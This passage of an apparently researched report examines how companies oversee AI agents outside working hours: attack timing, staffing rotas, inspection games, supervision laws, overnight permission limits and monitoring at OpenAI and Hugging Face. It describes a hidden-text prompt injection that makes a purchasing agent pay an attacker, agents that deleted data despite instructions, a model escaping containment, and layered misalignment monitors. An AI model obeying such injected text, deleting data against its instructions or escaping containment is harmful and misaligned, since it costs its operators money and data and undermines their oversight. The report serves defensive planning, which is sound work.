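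The Hugging Face intrusion fits the even spread better, but unlike criminals, those agents had no interest in avoiding people. To settle the question, investigators would need to record the hour of entry and the hour of damage separately for many AI-run attacks. Such attacks may only now be common enough to count. As recently as 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered.

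### A malicious e-mail at 2 a.m. on a Sunday

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. A language model receives this text and its owner's instructions as one stream of words, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from its owner.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent reads suppliers' e-mails as they arrive and can pay invoices of up to $2,000 without approval. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, it receives what looks like a supplier's new price list. The message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay $2,000 to a new account every hour. The agent makes the first payment a minute later.

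| E-mail arrives | First person acts | False payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Tuesday, noon | 1 | $2,000 |
| Sunday, 2 a.m. | Monday, 9 a.m. | 31 | $62,000 |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Monday, 9 a.m. | 64 | $128,000 |

A human purchasing clerk would not have opened the e-mail until Monday and would not have seen the hidden text. The attacker can reach the agent on Sunday only because it is working then. The same e-mail would do twice the damage if the attacker sent it just after closing on Friday instead of at 2 a.m. on Sunday.

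The loss would be smaller if the bank held the payments until Monday, when staff might still cancel them.

Agents often ignore instructions that an attacker plants in an e-mail, and the hour has no direct effect on whether they obey. But at night the attacker may get more attempts before anyone notices. If each e-mail has a 1% chance of working and the attacker sends 20 different versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. During the day, someone might spot the third or fourth strange price list and block the sender.

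This argument depends on someone watching during the day. If the company gave the inbox to an agent so that nobody would have to read it, the agent may be just as unattended at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. The false payments would then continue until someone checked the accounts, and the hour of the e-mail would make little difference.

Attackers have used malicious prompts outside the laboratory. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 they injected prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, that looked for AI tools on infected machines and used ready-made prompts to make them search for configuration files. This is only partly comparable to an e-mail from outside, because the attackers' software was already on the machine.

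Neither account gives the hours of these attacks, so neither can show whether attackers prefer the night. Sophos charts attacks by hour, but its chart covers data theft, extortion, network breaches and ransomware, with no separate category for prompt injection.

Counting prompt injections by hour would also be harder than counting ransomware attacks. The sender of an e-mail controls when it arrives, but an attacker's text on a web page may sit for weeks until an agent reads it. If the agent checks suppliers' websites at 3 a.m., text planted at noon takes effect at 3 a.m., even though the attacker didn't choose that hour. A useful study would record when the attacker planted the text, when the agent read it and when the agent acted on it.

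### How much slower people respond

The Semperis survey found that many companies have fewer security staff at weekends, but how much this delays their response is less clear. Sophos found that intrusions went undetected for a median of two days among customers whose systems it monitored, compared with five days among organisations that called for help. This suggests that monitoring shortens intrusions, although the two groups may differ in other ways and the figures don't separate nights from days.

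In nearly half of the cases that Kutscher summarises, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else. Better night cover would help less in those cases if the victim's own tools had missed the intruder entirely. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and any 14-day period includes two weekends. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The hour at which a spy gets in therefore hardly matters, but timing could still matter when an attacker deletes backups.

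AI attackers may be easier to notice than human ones. The SANS Institute recommends planting decoy passwords that no legitimate user would touch. It expects a hurried agent to trigger an alarm by touching one within the first hour, while a careful human intruder might avoid them. Even when an attack is detected at night, the alarm is useful only if it wakes someone with the authority to act, or if software can safely act in their place.

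### If the attack takes only seconds

One objection is that people are too slow to stop a machine at any hour, so it doesn't matter whether they are at their desks or asleep. The SANS Institute estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

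The objection holds for only some attacks. The table uses the earlier formula for harm that builds up at a constant rate to compare a daytime analyst who acts after 15 minutes with a 9-to-5 team that is away for a weeknight or a weekend. The times come from the figures above, but they are only realistic examples because they measure different stages of an attack.

| Time the harm takes | Prevented after 15 minutes | After 16 hours (weeknight) | After 64 hours (weekend) |
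|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds (fastest breakout) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 minutes (average breakout) | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 15.4 hours (median GPT-6.2 Astra run) | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days (Sophos' median time to detection) | Over 99% | 78% | 11% |
| 14 days (Mandiant's median time to detection) | Over 99% | 95% | 81% |

The time of day makes no difference in the top row, because even the daytime analyst is too late. It matters a great deal in the next two rows, because the analyst can prevent much of the harm that would occur in full while the team is away.

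So the time of day can matter more when an attack is faster. A team that returns after a weeknight can still prevent most of the harm if it takes three days, but not if it takes 15 hours. Daytime cover loses its advantage only when the attack is faster than the daytime response.

The hand-off between criminal groups has changed in the same way. In 2022, if a minor malware alert arrived at 1 a.m., the group that would do the serious damage typically wouldn't have access until after 9 a.m., when staff were back. Now it may have access before anyone could read the alert. Kutscher therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion. To do this, many night teams would have to change which alerts they page people for.

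An attacker that acts quickly can still take a while to do harm. The agents inside Hugging Face issued commands at machine speed, but they needed time to find their way around the network and decide what to copy, which left time for someone to interrupt them.

The hour of an attack also affects recovery, however fast the attack was, because someone has to restore the data, call the bank and warn customers. If restoring a database takes four hours, starting 16 hours late makes the outage five times as long. If rebuilding takes three weeks, the same delay adds only about 3%. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups and the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, which makes recovery take longer. For the worst attacks, a late start may matter less to the total outage than whether a usable backup survives.

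### How far the worst hour matters

The worst-covered hour matters even if most attackers don't choose when to strike. Suppose a security team works 9 to 5 on weekdays, one attacker in five waits until it leaves on Friday, and the others strike at random times. The average wait for a response is then 25 hours, and the Friday attackers account for just over half of it.

Ransomware crews seem unwilling to wait for the worst hour, probably because an intruder who lingers in a network risks detection. A crew that strikes as soon as it is ready if the office is closed, and otherwise waits until closing time that day, would get an average of 21 hours before the 9-to-5 team responds. Random timing would give it 15 hours, and waiting for Friday evening would give it 64. Planning for the worst hour therefore overstates the danger from most crews.

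Someone who attacks an agent by e-mail doesn't have this problem. They haven't broken into anything, so they can write the message on Monday and schedule it for Friday evening without giving the victim anything to detect. They can also learn when nobody is watching. Weekends and public holidays are common knowledge, and an instant, detailed answer to a harmless question at 3 a.m. suggests that an agent is handling the inbox alone. The worst-hour argument is therefore stronger in principle for agents than for the networks that supplied most of the evidence, but nobody has yet shown that attackers exploit this advantage.

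A misaligned agent could itself prefer to act when nobody is watching, but it would be deciding how to behave, whereas an outside attacker decides when to attack someone else's system.

An average can obscure this exposure. If the 9-to-5 team added full night cover from Monday to Thursday, the average wait for an event at a random moment would fall from 15.2 hours to 12.2, but an attacker who waited for Friday evening would still have 64 hours before the team returned.

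## Scheduling human oversight around the clock

Only someone available at the weekend can stop an attacker who waits for Friday evening. Covering every hour of the week takes more people than it might seem, so most organisations have to choose which hours to cover and how.

### What it costs to fill one seat

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That leaves no room for illness, holidays or training. If these take up eight weeks a year, each person works 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the seat needs five people.

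The security vendor UnderDefense (2026) also starts from 4.2 analysts but estimates that five or six are realistically needed, at $100,000–180,000 per analyst per year. Expel's *How much does it cost to build and operate a 24×7 SOC* puts the minimum for a security operations centre at 8–12 analysts. The two estimates are compatible if Expel assumes two analysts on duty at a time, which takes about ten. Both companies sell outsourced monitoring and benefit if hiring looks expensive, but the basic arithmetic doesn't depend on their figures.

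A company whose staff already watch its agents from 9 to 5 on weekdays only has to cover the other 128 hours of the week, which takes about 3.8 people. At UnderDefense's rates, they would cost $380,000–684,000 a year, or $57–103 per off-hour.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the agents could do. At the rate it was spending, the accounting agent in Mandiant's case would have cost $800,000 over a weeknight. Preventing one such loss every two years would justify the lower figure. The DN42 agent would have cost $17,400 over a weekend, which doesn't justify hiring four people. One person can watch many agents, so the cost per agent may be low. But that person can fall behind, as Waymo's staff did, if many agents need help at once.

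A company that can afford to staff only half of its off-hours should usually start with the weekend. The weekend is as long as the four weeknights combined, so it costs about the same to staff. But for events that occur at random times, covering the weekend cuts the average wait for a human from 15.2 hours to 3.0, while covering the weeknights cuts it by only three hours. The case for the weekend is weaker for ransomware, which is more frequent per hour on weeknights.

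### Night shifts, on-call rotas and distant offices

A night shift gives the shortest delay in responding because someone is already at the screen. Packt's *SOC environment responsibilities*, a guide to running security operations centres, describes the typical single-office arrangement as four crews on 12-hour shifts, two by day and two by night. Each crew works an average of 42 hours a week, not counting leave.

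An on-call rota is cheaper because most of the people on it aren't working at any given moment. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the company's rules for its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Two engineers are on call at a time, a primary and a secondary, and nobody may spend more than a quarter of their time on call. A team at one site therefore needs at least eight engineers, each on call for one week in four.

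Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) reports that Google's standard on-call response times are 30 minutes and five minutes. An engineer who has 30 minutes to respond can go to the cinema with a laptop, but one who has five can barely leave home. For on-call time outside the normal working day, Google paid 33% of the usual rate for the 30-minute response and 66% for the five-minute response.

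At those rates, having one person on call for the 128 off-hours in a week costs 42 hours' pay, or about one extra salary, for a 30-minute response. A five-minute response costs 2.1 salaries. Paying the secondary the same rate raises that to 4.2 salaries, more than the 3.8 needed to keep one person awake at a desk. A company that needs an answer within five minutes may therefore do better with a night shift.

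The secondary is most useful when the primary misses a page. If the primary misses one page in ten, as in the earlier example, adding a secondary who is paged an hour later and also misses one in ten cuts the Friday attacker's average time from 7.3 hours to 1.7. But a secondary can't help if the monitoring never pages anyone, as happened at Hugging Face.

Companies with offices around the world can avoid night work by handing oversight from one office to the next ("follow the sun"). Three offices eight hours apart, each working 9 to 5, cover Monday to Friday but leave a 48-hour gap at the weekend, because Saturday is a day off in most countries. If an event happens at a random moment, the average wait for someone on duty is 6.9 hours. An office in a country with a Friday–Saturday weekend, such as Bangladesh, could shorten the gap by covering part of Sunday.

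Two sites can share on-call duty instead. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an engineer's blog post, recommends 6–9 people at each site and describes a split that worked well, with Europe on call from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and California from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., so nobody has to answer a page in the middle of the night.

The table compares these arrangements with one person on duty or on call at a time. The costs cover off-hours only and use Google's pay rates for on-call time.

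| Arrangement | Response gap | Cost in salaries | Handovers per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour shifts at one site | Minutes | 3.8 | 21 |
| On call at one site, 5-minute response | 5 minutes if the person answers | 2.1 | 1 |
| On call at one site, 30-minute response | 30 minutes if the person answers | 1.1 | 1 |
| On call at two sites, 30-minute response | 30 minutes if the person answers | 0.8 | 14 |
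| Three offices, weekdays only | Minutes, but up to 48 hours at weekends | Little, if suitable staff already work there | 14 |

There seem to be no published error rates for handovers under these rotas, but the chance that a handover will interrupt an investigation can be estimated. For a two-hour investigation that starts at a random time, it is 25% with 8-hour shifts, 17% with 12-hour shifts and about 1% with a weekly on-call rota. The weekly figure is too low, because an engineer who has been up since 3 a.m. will often pass the problem to a colleague in the morning.

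Many companies are too small for any of these rotas. Google's later chapter *On-Call* responds to readers who pointed out that they had fewer engineers than Google and no second site. Small companies can pay an outside firm to watch the agent at night, provided the contract lets the firm's analysts stop it.

On-call cover for an unattended agent depends on software detecting the problem, because nobody is nearby to raise the alarm. In the Pennsylvania hospital trial, by contrast, residents were at the bedside and could call a specialist.

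### Brief checks and inspection games

When harm builds up slowly, a company may not need anyone to watch continuously. Suppose a member of the 9-to-5 team logs in for 15 minutes at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on both Saturday and Sunday. The longest gap falls from 64 hours to 16, and the average wait for a random event falls from 15.2 hours to 5.7. If a quick look is enough to reveal the problem, this hour of work reduces both figures more than staffing all four weeknights would. An attacker who knows the schedule can still strike just after a check and have up to 16 hours before the next one.

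Game theorists have studied how to time such checks since the 1960s. Von Stengel (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying rules they have an incentive to break. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) shows how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

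Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present Dresher's problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. In a small version with two nights and one inspection, the smuggler can make one trip and learns after the first night whether the inspector came. A successful trip is worth 1 to the smuggler, getting caught is worth −1, and staying home is worth 0.

Let p be the chance that the inspector comes on the first night. A trip that night fails with probability p, so it is worth 1 − 2p on average. If the smuggler waits, then with probability p the inspector has used up the inspection and the second night is safe. Otherwise the inspector is sure to come on the second night, and the smuggler stays at home. Waiting is therefore worth p on average.

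The inspector does best by making the smuggler's two options equally attractive, so that 1 − 2p = p. This gives p = 1/3, and the smuggler can expect only 1/3 from either option. If the inspector tossed a coin instead, the smuggler could expect 1/2 by waiting. If the inspector always came on the same night, the smuggler would go on the other night and gain 1.

The inspector should usually save the inspection because it deters the smuggler only until it is used. In a more general game, an inspector who commits to the right random strategy can induce the other side to obey the rules as long as inspections remain, according to an abstract of a talk by von Stengel, published by MS2Discovery. A company that makes all its weekend checks on Saturday leaves Sunday safe for an intruder who can see when staff log in.

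### Choosing which shift to watch

Security games model a similar problem, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every place or time an attacker might choose. *Stackelberg* security games assume that the defender commits to a random schedule and that the attacker learns the probabilities before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes legitimate doubts about whether this assumption always fits. In the example below, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the best schedule is the same whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities.

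Suppose a company can watch its agents during either the day or the night, but not both. A daytime attack costs it 10 if nobody is watching and 2 if someone is. A night attack costs 20 unwatched and 4 watched. If the company watches the night with probability p, the expected losses are:

Day attack: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Night attack: 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p

The attacker picks whichever option causes the larger loss. The company can minimize that loss by making the two losses equal, which gives 24p = 18, or p = 0.75.

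| Schedule | Loss from day attack | Loss from night attack | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the day | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Always watch the night | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Watch each half the time | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Watch the night with probability 0.75 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An even split between day and night is worse than watching every night. Most of the improvement comes from moving the watch from day to night, which cuts the worst loss from 20 to 10. Randomising the schedule reduces it by a further fifth.

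The company has to choose between night and day by a random draw, with a 75% chance of night. A fixed cycle of three nights and then one day also covers 75% of nights, but an attacker who works out the cycle can strike on the fourth night and cause a loss of 20. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the odds but would gain from knowing the result of a draw, so the company should make each draw shortly before the shift and keep the result out of any calendar that an intruder, or one of its own agents, could read.

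Randomising also fails if the attacker can tell whether anyone is watching, because they can wait for an unwatched night. It is hard on staff, too, who can't plan their sleep if night shifts are drawn that afternoon. A practical compromise is to keep working hours regular and randomise the times of brief checks, which someone can do from home.

### Why accidents need a different schedule

The timing of accidents doesn't depend on the rota, so the company has no reason to hide it. It should watch whichever shift it saves more by watching, on average. In the example, watching saves 8 for each daytime accident and 16 for each night accident, so the company should always watch the night shift if more than a third of accidents happen at night.

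If accidents are equally common day and night, always watching at night gives an average loss of 7, compared with 8 for the random schedule. If 80% happen by day, perhaps because the agents do their riskiest work then, always watching by day gives an average loss of 5.6. But an attacker who discovered that schedule would strike at night and cause a loss of 20.

Most companies face both accidents and attackers who choose their time. If accidents are split evenly between day and night, the 75% draw gives the lowest total loss as long as these attackers cause more than a third of all events. Below that share, watching every night gives a lower loss. The right rota therefore depends partly on how many attackers choose their hours, which nobody has measured for attacks on AI agents.

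### Random patrols in Los Angeles

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began randomising their road checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's research group that gave more weight to some terminals than to others. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly afterwards, and the police kept using the program for ten years.

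A rise in seizures is weak evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer. Seizures might also rise because officers search more people or because more people carry contraband, and attacks on airports are so rare that the researchers couldn't measure ARMOR's effect on them.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes similar programs for US air marshals and the Coast Guard, but calls TRUSTS, used on the Los Angeles Metro, the only one that researchers had truly evaluated in the field. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports that a deployment on the Metro worked better against fare evasion than static methods. This supports the theory, although most fare evaders probably put much less effort into studying patrols than a criminal would put into studying a company.

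*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) found few practical uses of game theory in computer security. One reason it gives is that security analysts are so busy monitoring networks that they have little time to work with game theorists.

### Laws that tie supervision to operating hours

Companies in some industries can't decide for themselves which hours to monitor. The closest legal model for AI agents is Article 16 of RTS 6, a European standard for firms that trade by algorithm, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The British text, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to monitor its algorithms in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues". Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function must do this.

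The duty therefore applies whenever the software is trading, even outside staff working hours. A firm with nobody to monitor its algorithm at 3 a.m. must stop it from trading then. The article doesn't specify how many people must be monitoring, and staff who are monitoring trades can still fail to recognise what is going wrong, as happened with Citigroup's $444 billion order.

The words "real time" matter because "continuous" monitoring can be less frequent. The next article of the same standard requires "continuous" monitoring of market and credit risk, and ESMA's *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017) explains that checks during the day or at the end of the day can satisfy that requirement. A rule requiring "continuous" oversight of AI agents might therefore allow a whole night to pass between checks.

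US rules for nuclear reactors are stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced its minimum staffing table in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. The current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a licensed operator at the controls "at all times" while the reactor is running. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two other operators on every shift. At five people per seat, those four seats require about 20 licensed staff.

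The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken even short absences seriously. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a supervisor who left a control room for about 40 seconds. At the Byron plant in 1993, the control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes because one had gone on a tour and the replacement had left to look into an equipment problem. The remaining operators didn't notice until someone called to speak to a senior colleague.

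Automation can change how many people a plant needs, but the company has to justify a smaller crew. Under NRC guidance, reviewers check that a plant's staffing plan and analyses support any exemption from the minimum. A newer rule for commercial reactors, the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, replaces the fixed staffing table with a plan that the NRC must approve. Even for plants designed to cope with accidents without human help, the plan must provide for continual monitoring and a responsible person at all times. Operators must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a stop button that the on-call engineer can use from home.

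The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI, but it is the least specific about hours. It covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so it does not apply to many office agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" and stop them safely.

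That phrase could mean every hour the system runs, or the months or years after a company starts using it. In either case, Article 14 requires a system that people are able to oversee, not that someone be awake. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but leaves it free to arrange its own resources, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* shows.

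| Rule | When supervision applies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 16 | "During the hours" when the firm sends orders | Not fixed |
| US reactor staffing rule | "At all times" during operation | Fixed minimum per shift |
| Newer US reactor rule | "At all times" during the operating phase | Set in a plan that the NRC approves |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is "in use" | No general minimum |

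Only the trading rule mentions hours, but "at all times" in the reactor rules clearly includes nights and weekends. The European Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the duties of companies that supply and use high-risk systems, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. They could clarify whether a system that runs all night needs someone on call.

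The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products (*Digital Omnibus on AI*; amended text on EUR-Lex). Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore start using a high-risk agent in November 2027 without these duties, but it would probably lose the exemption at the agent's first major redesign.

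## Limiting what agents may do when nobody is on duty

Most companies that can't watch their AI agents at night can let them keep working with fewer powers than they have by day, instead of stopping them as a trading firm must under the British rule.

These limits hold only if the agent can't lift them. Yue told an agent to ask before acting, and Replit's customer declared a freeze, but these were only instructions, and the agents deleted data anyway. A limit is much stronger when the systems the agent uses enforce it. For example, a database can reject every deletion from the agent's account after 5 p.m., even if the agent has forgotten its instructions.

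The simplest way to switch an agent's permissions on and off is a timetable, but it will be wrong whenever someone leaves early or forgets to enter a public holiday. A company can instead have full permissions expire after a set time, such as an hour, unless someone on duty renews them. If that person goes home, the agent drops to its night permissions within the hour. The drawback is that someone has to click every hour, and people may learn to do so without looking at what the agent is doing.

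### Reading and drafting

Short of switching the agent off, the strictest of these limits is to let it read and prepare work at night but change nothing. At closing time, the company withdraws the credentials that let the agent alter records or send messages, and leaves those that only let it look things up.

Some agents would lose little if they could only read data while nobody is on duty. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro, Amazon's coding service. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent had a diagnosis and a recommended next step ready in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer only had to decide. Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so in a job with 200 calls, about six would have to wait for a person. That delay matters little for an agent that diagnoses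 faults, but an agent that issues refunds could not complete any until someone was back on duty.

Work waiting for approval also piles up. An agent that drafts ten replies an hour would leave 640 by Monday morning, and one person would need more than ten hours to read them at a minute each. That reviewer would probably start approving drafts unread, in which case the limit would delay mistakes without preventing them.

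An agent with read-only access can still leak data if it can reach outside websites, because an attacker may trick it into passing on what it reads. An agent that has access to customer records overnight therefore needs limits on where it can send data as well as on what it can change.

### Holds on irrevocable actions

A hold is narrower. The agent can do most of its work, but the bank or hosting company keeps any request for a large payment or a permanent deletion until a person approves it. With an undo period, the action becomes final unless someone cancels it in time, so the period has to outlast the longest absence. Railway's 48-hour period is shorter than the British Easter break, which lasts 112 hours, from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning. Counting the period in working days, as British law does for suspicious payments, avoids this problem.

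Whoever carries out the action should apply the hold. A hold at Railway could have covered every token, while one in the software of PocketOS's agent might have missed the stray token the agent used.

Deciding which actions need a hold is harder. Deleting a storage volume is reversible if the backups are somewhere else, but PocketOS's were on the same volume. An e-mail to one colleague is usually harmless, but nobody can recall a wrong price list from 5,000 customers. Companies that hold too few actions will miss cases like these, while holding too many will bring back the Monday queue. Holds also cause delays, so a supplier who needs paying on Saturday will have to wait.

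### One agent over a weekend

Caps limit the damage without anyone having to judge each action. Suppose a company's agent rents cloud servers to process data. It can spend up to $500 an hour, but its ordinary work costs $50 an hour. The staff leave at 5 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday.

If the agent gets stuck in a loop just after they leave and spends as fast as it can, it will spend $32,000 by Monday. A $2,000 cap for the weekend would stop it at 9 p.m. on Friday. But on a normal weekend, the same cap would stop it at 9 a.m. on Sunday, with 24 hours of work left. The table compares this cap with some alternatives.

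| Limit | Most the agent can spend by Monday | Normal work finished |
|---|---|---|
| $500 an hour only | $32,000 | All |
| $100 an hour | $6,400 | All |
| $2,000 for the weekend | $2,000 | 40 of 64 hours |
| $1,000, renewed at each of four brief checks | $1,000 if the next check reveals the loop, $5,000 if none does | All |
| Agent off | $0 | None |

The renewable cap uses the 15-minute checks described earlier, at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday. Among the limits that let all the work finish, it gives the lowest exposure, but someone has to log in four times over the weekend.

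Whether the plain $2,000 cap is worthwhile depends on how often loops happen. A loop that starts at a random moment in the weekend runs for 32 hours on average and costs $16,000, so the cap saves at least $14,000. If work left unfinished because of the cap costs the company $300 each weekend, the cap saves money overall if a loop happens at least once in about 47 weekends, or roughly once a year. A company with more reliable agents would do better with a higher cap.

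The spending cap has to count each charge before the agent incurs it. Cloud bills run about a day behind, as the DN42 case showed, so an agent whose cap relied on the bill would keep spending for another 24 hours and reach $14,000 in total. Ten agents capped at $2,000 each can lose $20,000 together, and they might all fail at once if they depend on the same broken tool.

### Caps on the number of actions

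An agent can do harm without spending money, so a company may also want to limit how many actions it takes per hour. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the damage by repeatedly acting on it. A cap limits how many times the agent can do so.

An hourly cap alone is not enough over a weekend. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case made more than 15,000 calls for about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 each. A cap of 500 calls an hour would have limited its spending to about $1,700 an hour, but it would still have spent about $107,000 if it had run from Friday evening to Monday morning. Preventing that would also have required a limit on the total, or a rule that ends the job after three failed attempts at the same record.

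Limiting the number of actions an agent may take doesn't help when a single action can do serious damage. IT Brief reports that an OpenAI model, faced with many stuck processes, issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

### Freezes before holidays

In a change freeze, a company stops releasing new code and settings shortly before a holiday and resumes when staff return. Facebook's records suggest that this would reduce failures during the break if the freeze covers agents as well as staff.

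A freeze mostly delays failures rather than preventing them. If a team and its agents make 20 changes a day and 2% go wrong, a four-day freeze delays 80 changes, including one or two that will fail. Those failures will happen when someone is there to fix them. But if the team releases all 80 changes on the first morning back, it may be hard to tell which one caused a failure, so the team should spread them over several days. It should also start the freeze a day or two early, since a bad setting can take days to cause a failure.

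Security fixes are the main exception to a holiday freeze on changes. An attacker can exploit a published flaw throughout the holiday, so a company that blocks every change to avoid its own mistakes may leave itself open to attack. The agent could prepare and test the fix, and an on-call engineer could release it.

### Pausing when nobody answers

These limits apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas an automatic pause takes effect only after an alert. Software pages the person on call and a timer starts. If nobody responds before the timer runs out, the agent stops.

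Having the agent pause when nobody answers a page limits the harm if on-call cover fails and the page goes unanswered until Monday. If the agent pauses after an hour without an answer, an attacker who starts working through it on Friday has at most one hour instead of 64.

The timer does nothing if the alert never becomes a page, as happened at Hugging Face. If tapping "acknowledge" on a phone stops the timer, a half-asleep engineer can also cancel the pause without looking into the alert. A stricter rule would pause the agent unless someone has investigated the alert and ruled out a problem.

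### What Hugging Face and OpenAI have changed

OpenAI has adopted the stricter kind of rule. Both companies announced changes after the July intrusion. Some are in force, but others may not be.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face pages someone within minutes for a severe alert, on any day | In force, by the company's account |
| OpenAI pages staff around the clock for the most severe alerts | In force since August at the latest |
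| OpenAI's staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | In force as an instruction to staff |
| OpenAI's systems end an evaluation if paged staff don't answer | Planned; unclear whether it is working |
| OpenAI's Control Room stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision | In force for all frontier research work |

Hugging Face listed its change among the steps it had already taken by 16 July, only days after the attack.

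OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the 30-minute rule as part of the "current implementation". The rule covers trial-and-error training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. OpenAI's own wording is weaker. It says only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", so a person still has to stop the run.

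The system is also meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between the first sign and the pause. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours from the alert.

An incident on Sunday 20 September tested the new arrangements. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, it was stopped about two hours late. Weekend cover had worked, so a stop triggered only by an unanswered alert would not have applied. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports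 that OpenAI then paused training for the second time.

OpenAI has since built a more dependable switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. When the monitoring software flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The system then refuses the job's next request for output from the model. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system caches earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

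Monitoring software can now pause a job directly, so OpenAI has most of what it needs to stop evaluations when nobody answers a page. OpenAI was still working on the software when it described that plan in its technical report, and it is unclear whether an unanswered page now triggers a stop.

Refusing output stops the agent from making new decisions, but it wouldn't by itself end what the agent has already started. If the DN42 agent had lost access to its model after an hour, the servers it had rented would have kept running and costing money. Pausing that kind of agent also requires switching off its servers.

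### AI monitors as the night watch

OpenAI's system relies on AI to decide which events to page someone about. Supporters of this approach think AI is better suited than people to overnight monitoring because it doesn't get tired and can read every step each agent takes. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that protection improves as the models do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* adds that agents that run longer have more chances to do something unwanted, and that no set of pre-release tests can anticipate every failure.

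OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring in layers. Detectors inside the model flag suspicious internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Flagged cases go to a second model for review, then to an investigating agent, then to a fuller automated investigation, and finally to people. Most activity never gets past the first layer, which takes little compute.

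Hugging Face's experience offers some evidence for the approach. Its AI triage linked the signals that revealed the July intrusion, although it did not get anyone to respond on the Saturday. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Monitoring is reasonably priced. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it watches. At that rate, it costs less than a night worker at $57–103 an hour if the agents use less than about $285–515 of computing an hour. Most companies' agents probably use far less, although a monitor and a night worker don't do the same job.

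Some engineers, such as Boris Tane, want AI to respond to incidents as well. Smaller teams are the least able to fill an on-call rota, and Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that AI agents already help them find the causes of failures and patch them faster.

### Weaknesses the monitor shares with the agent

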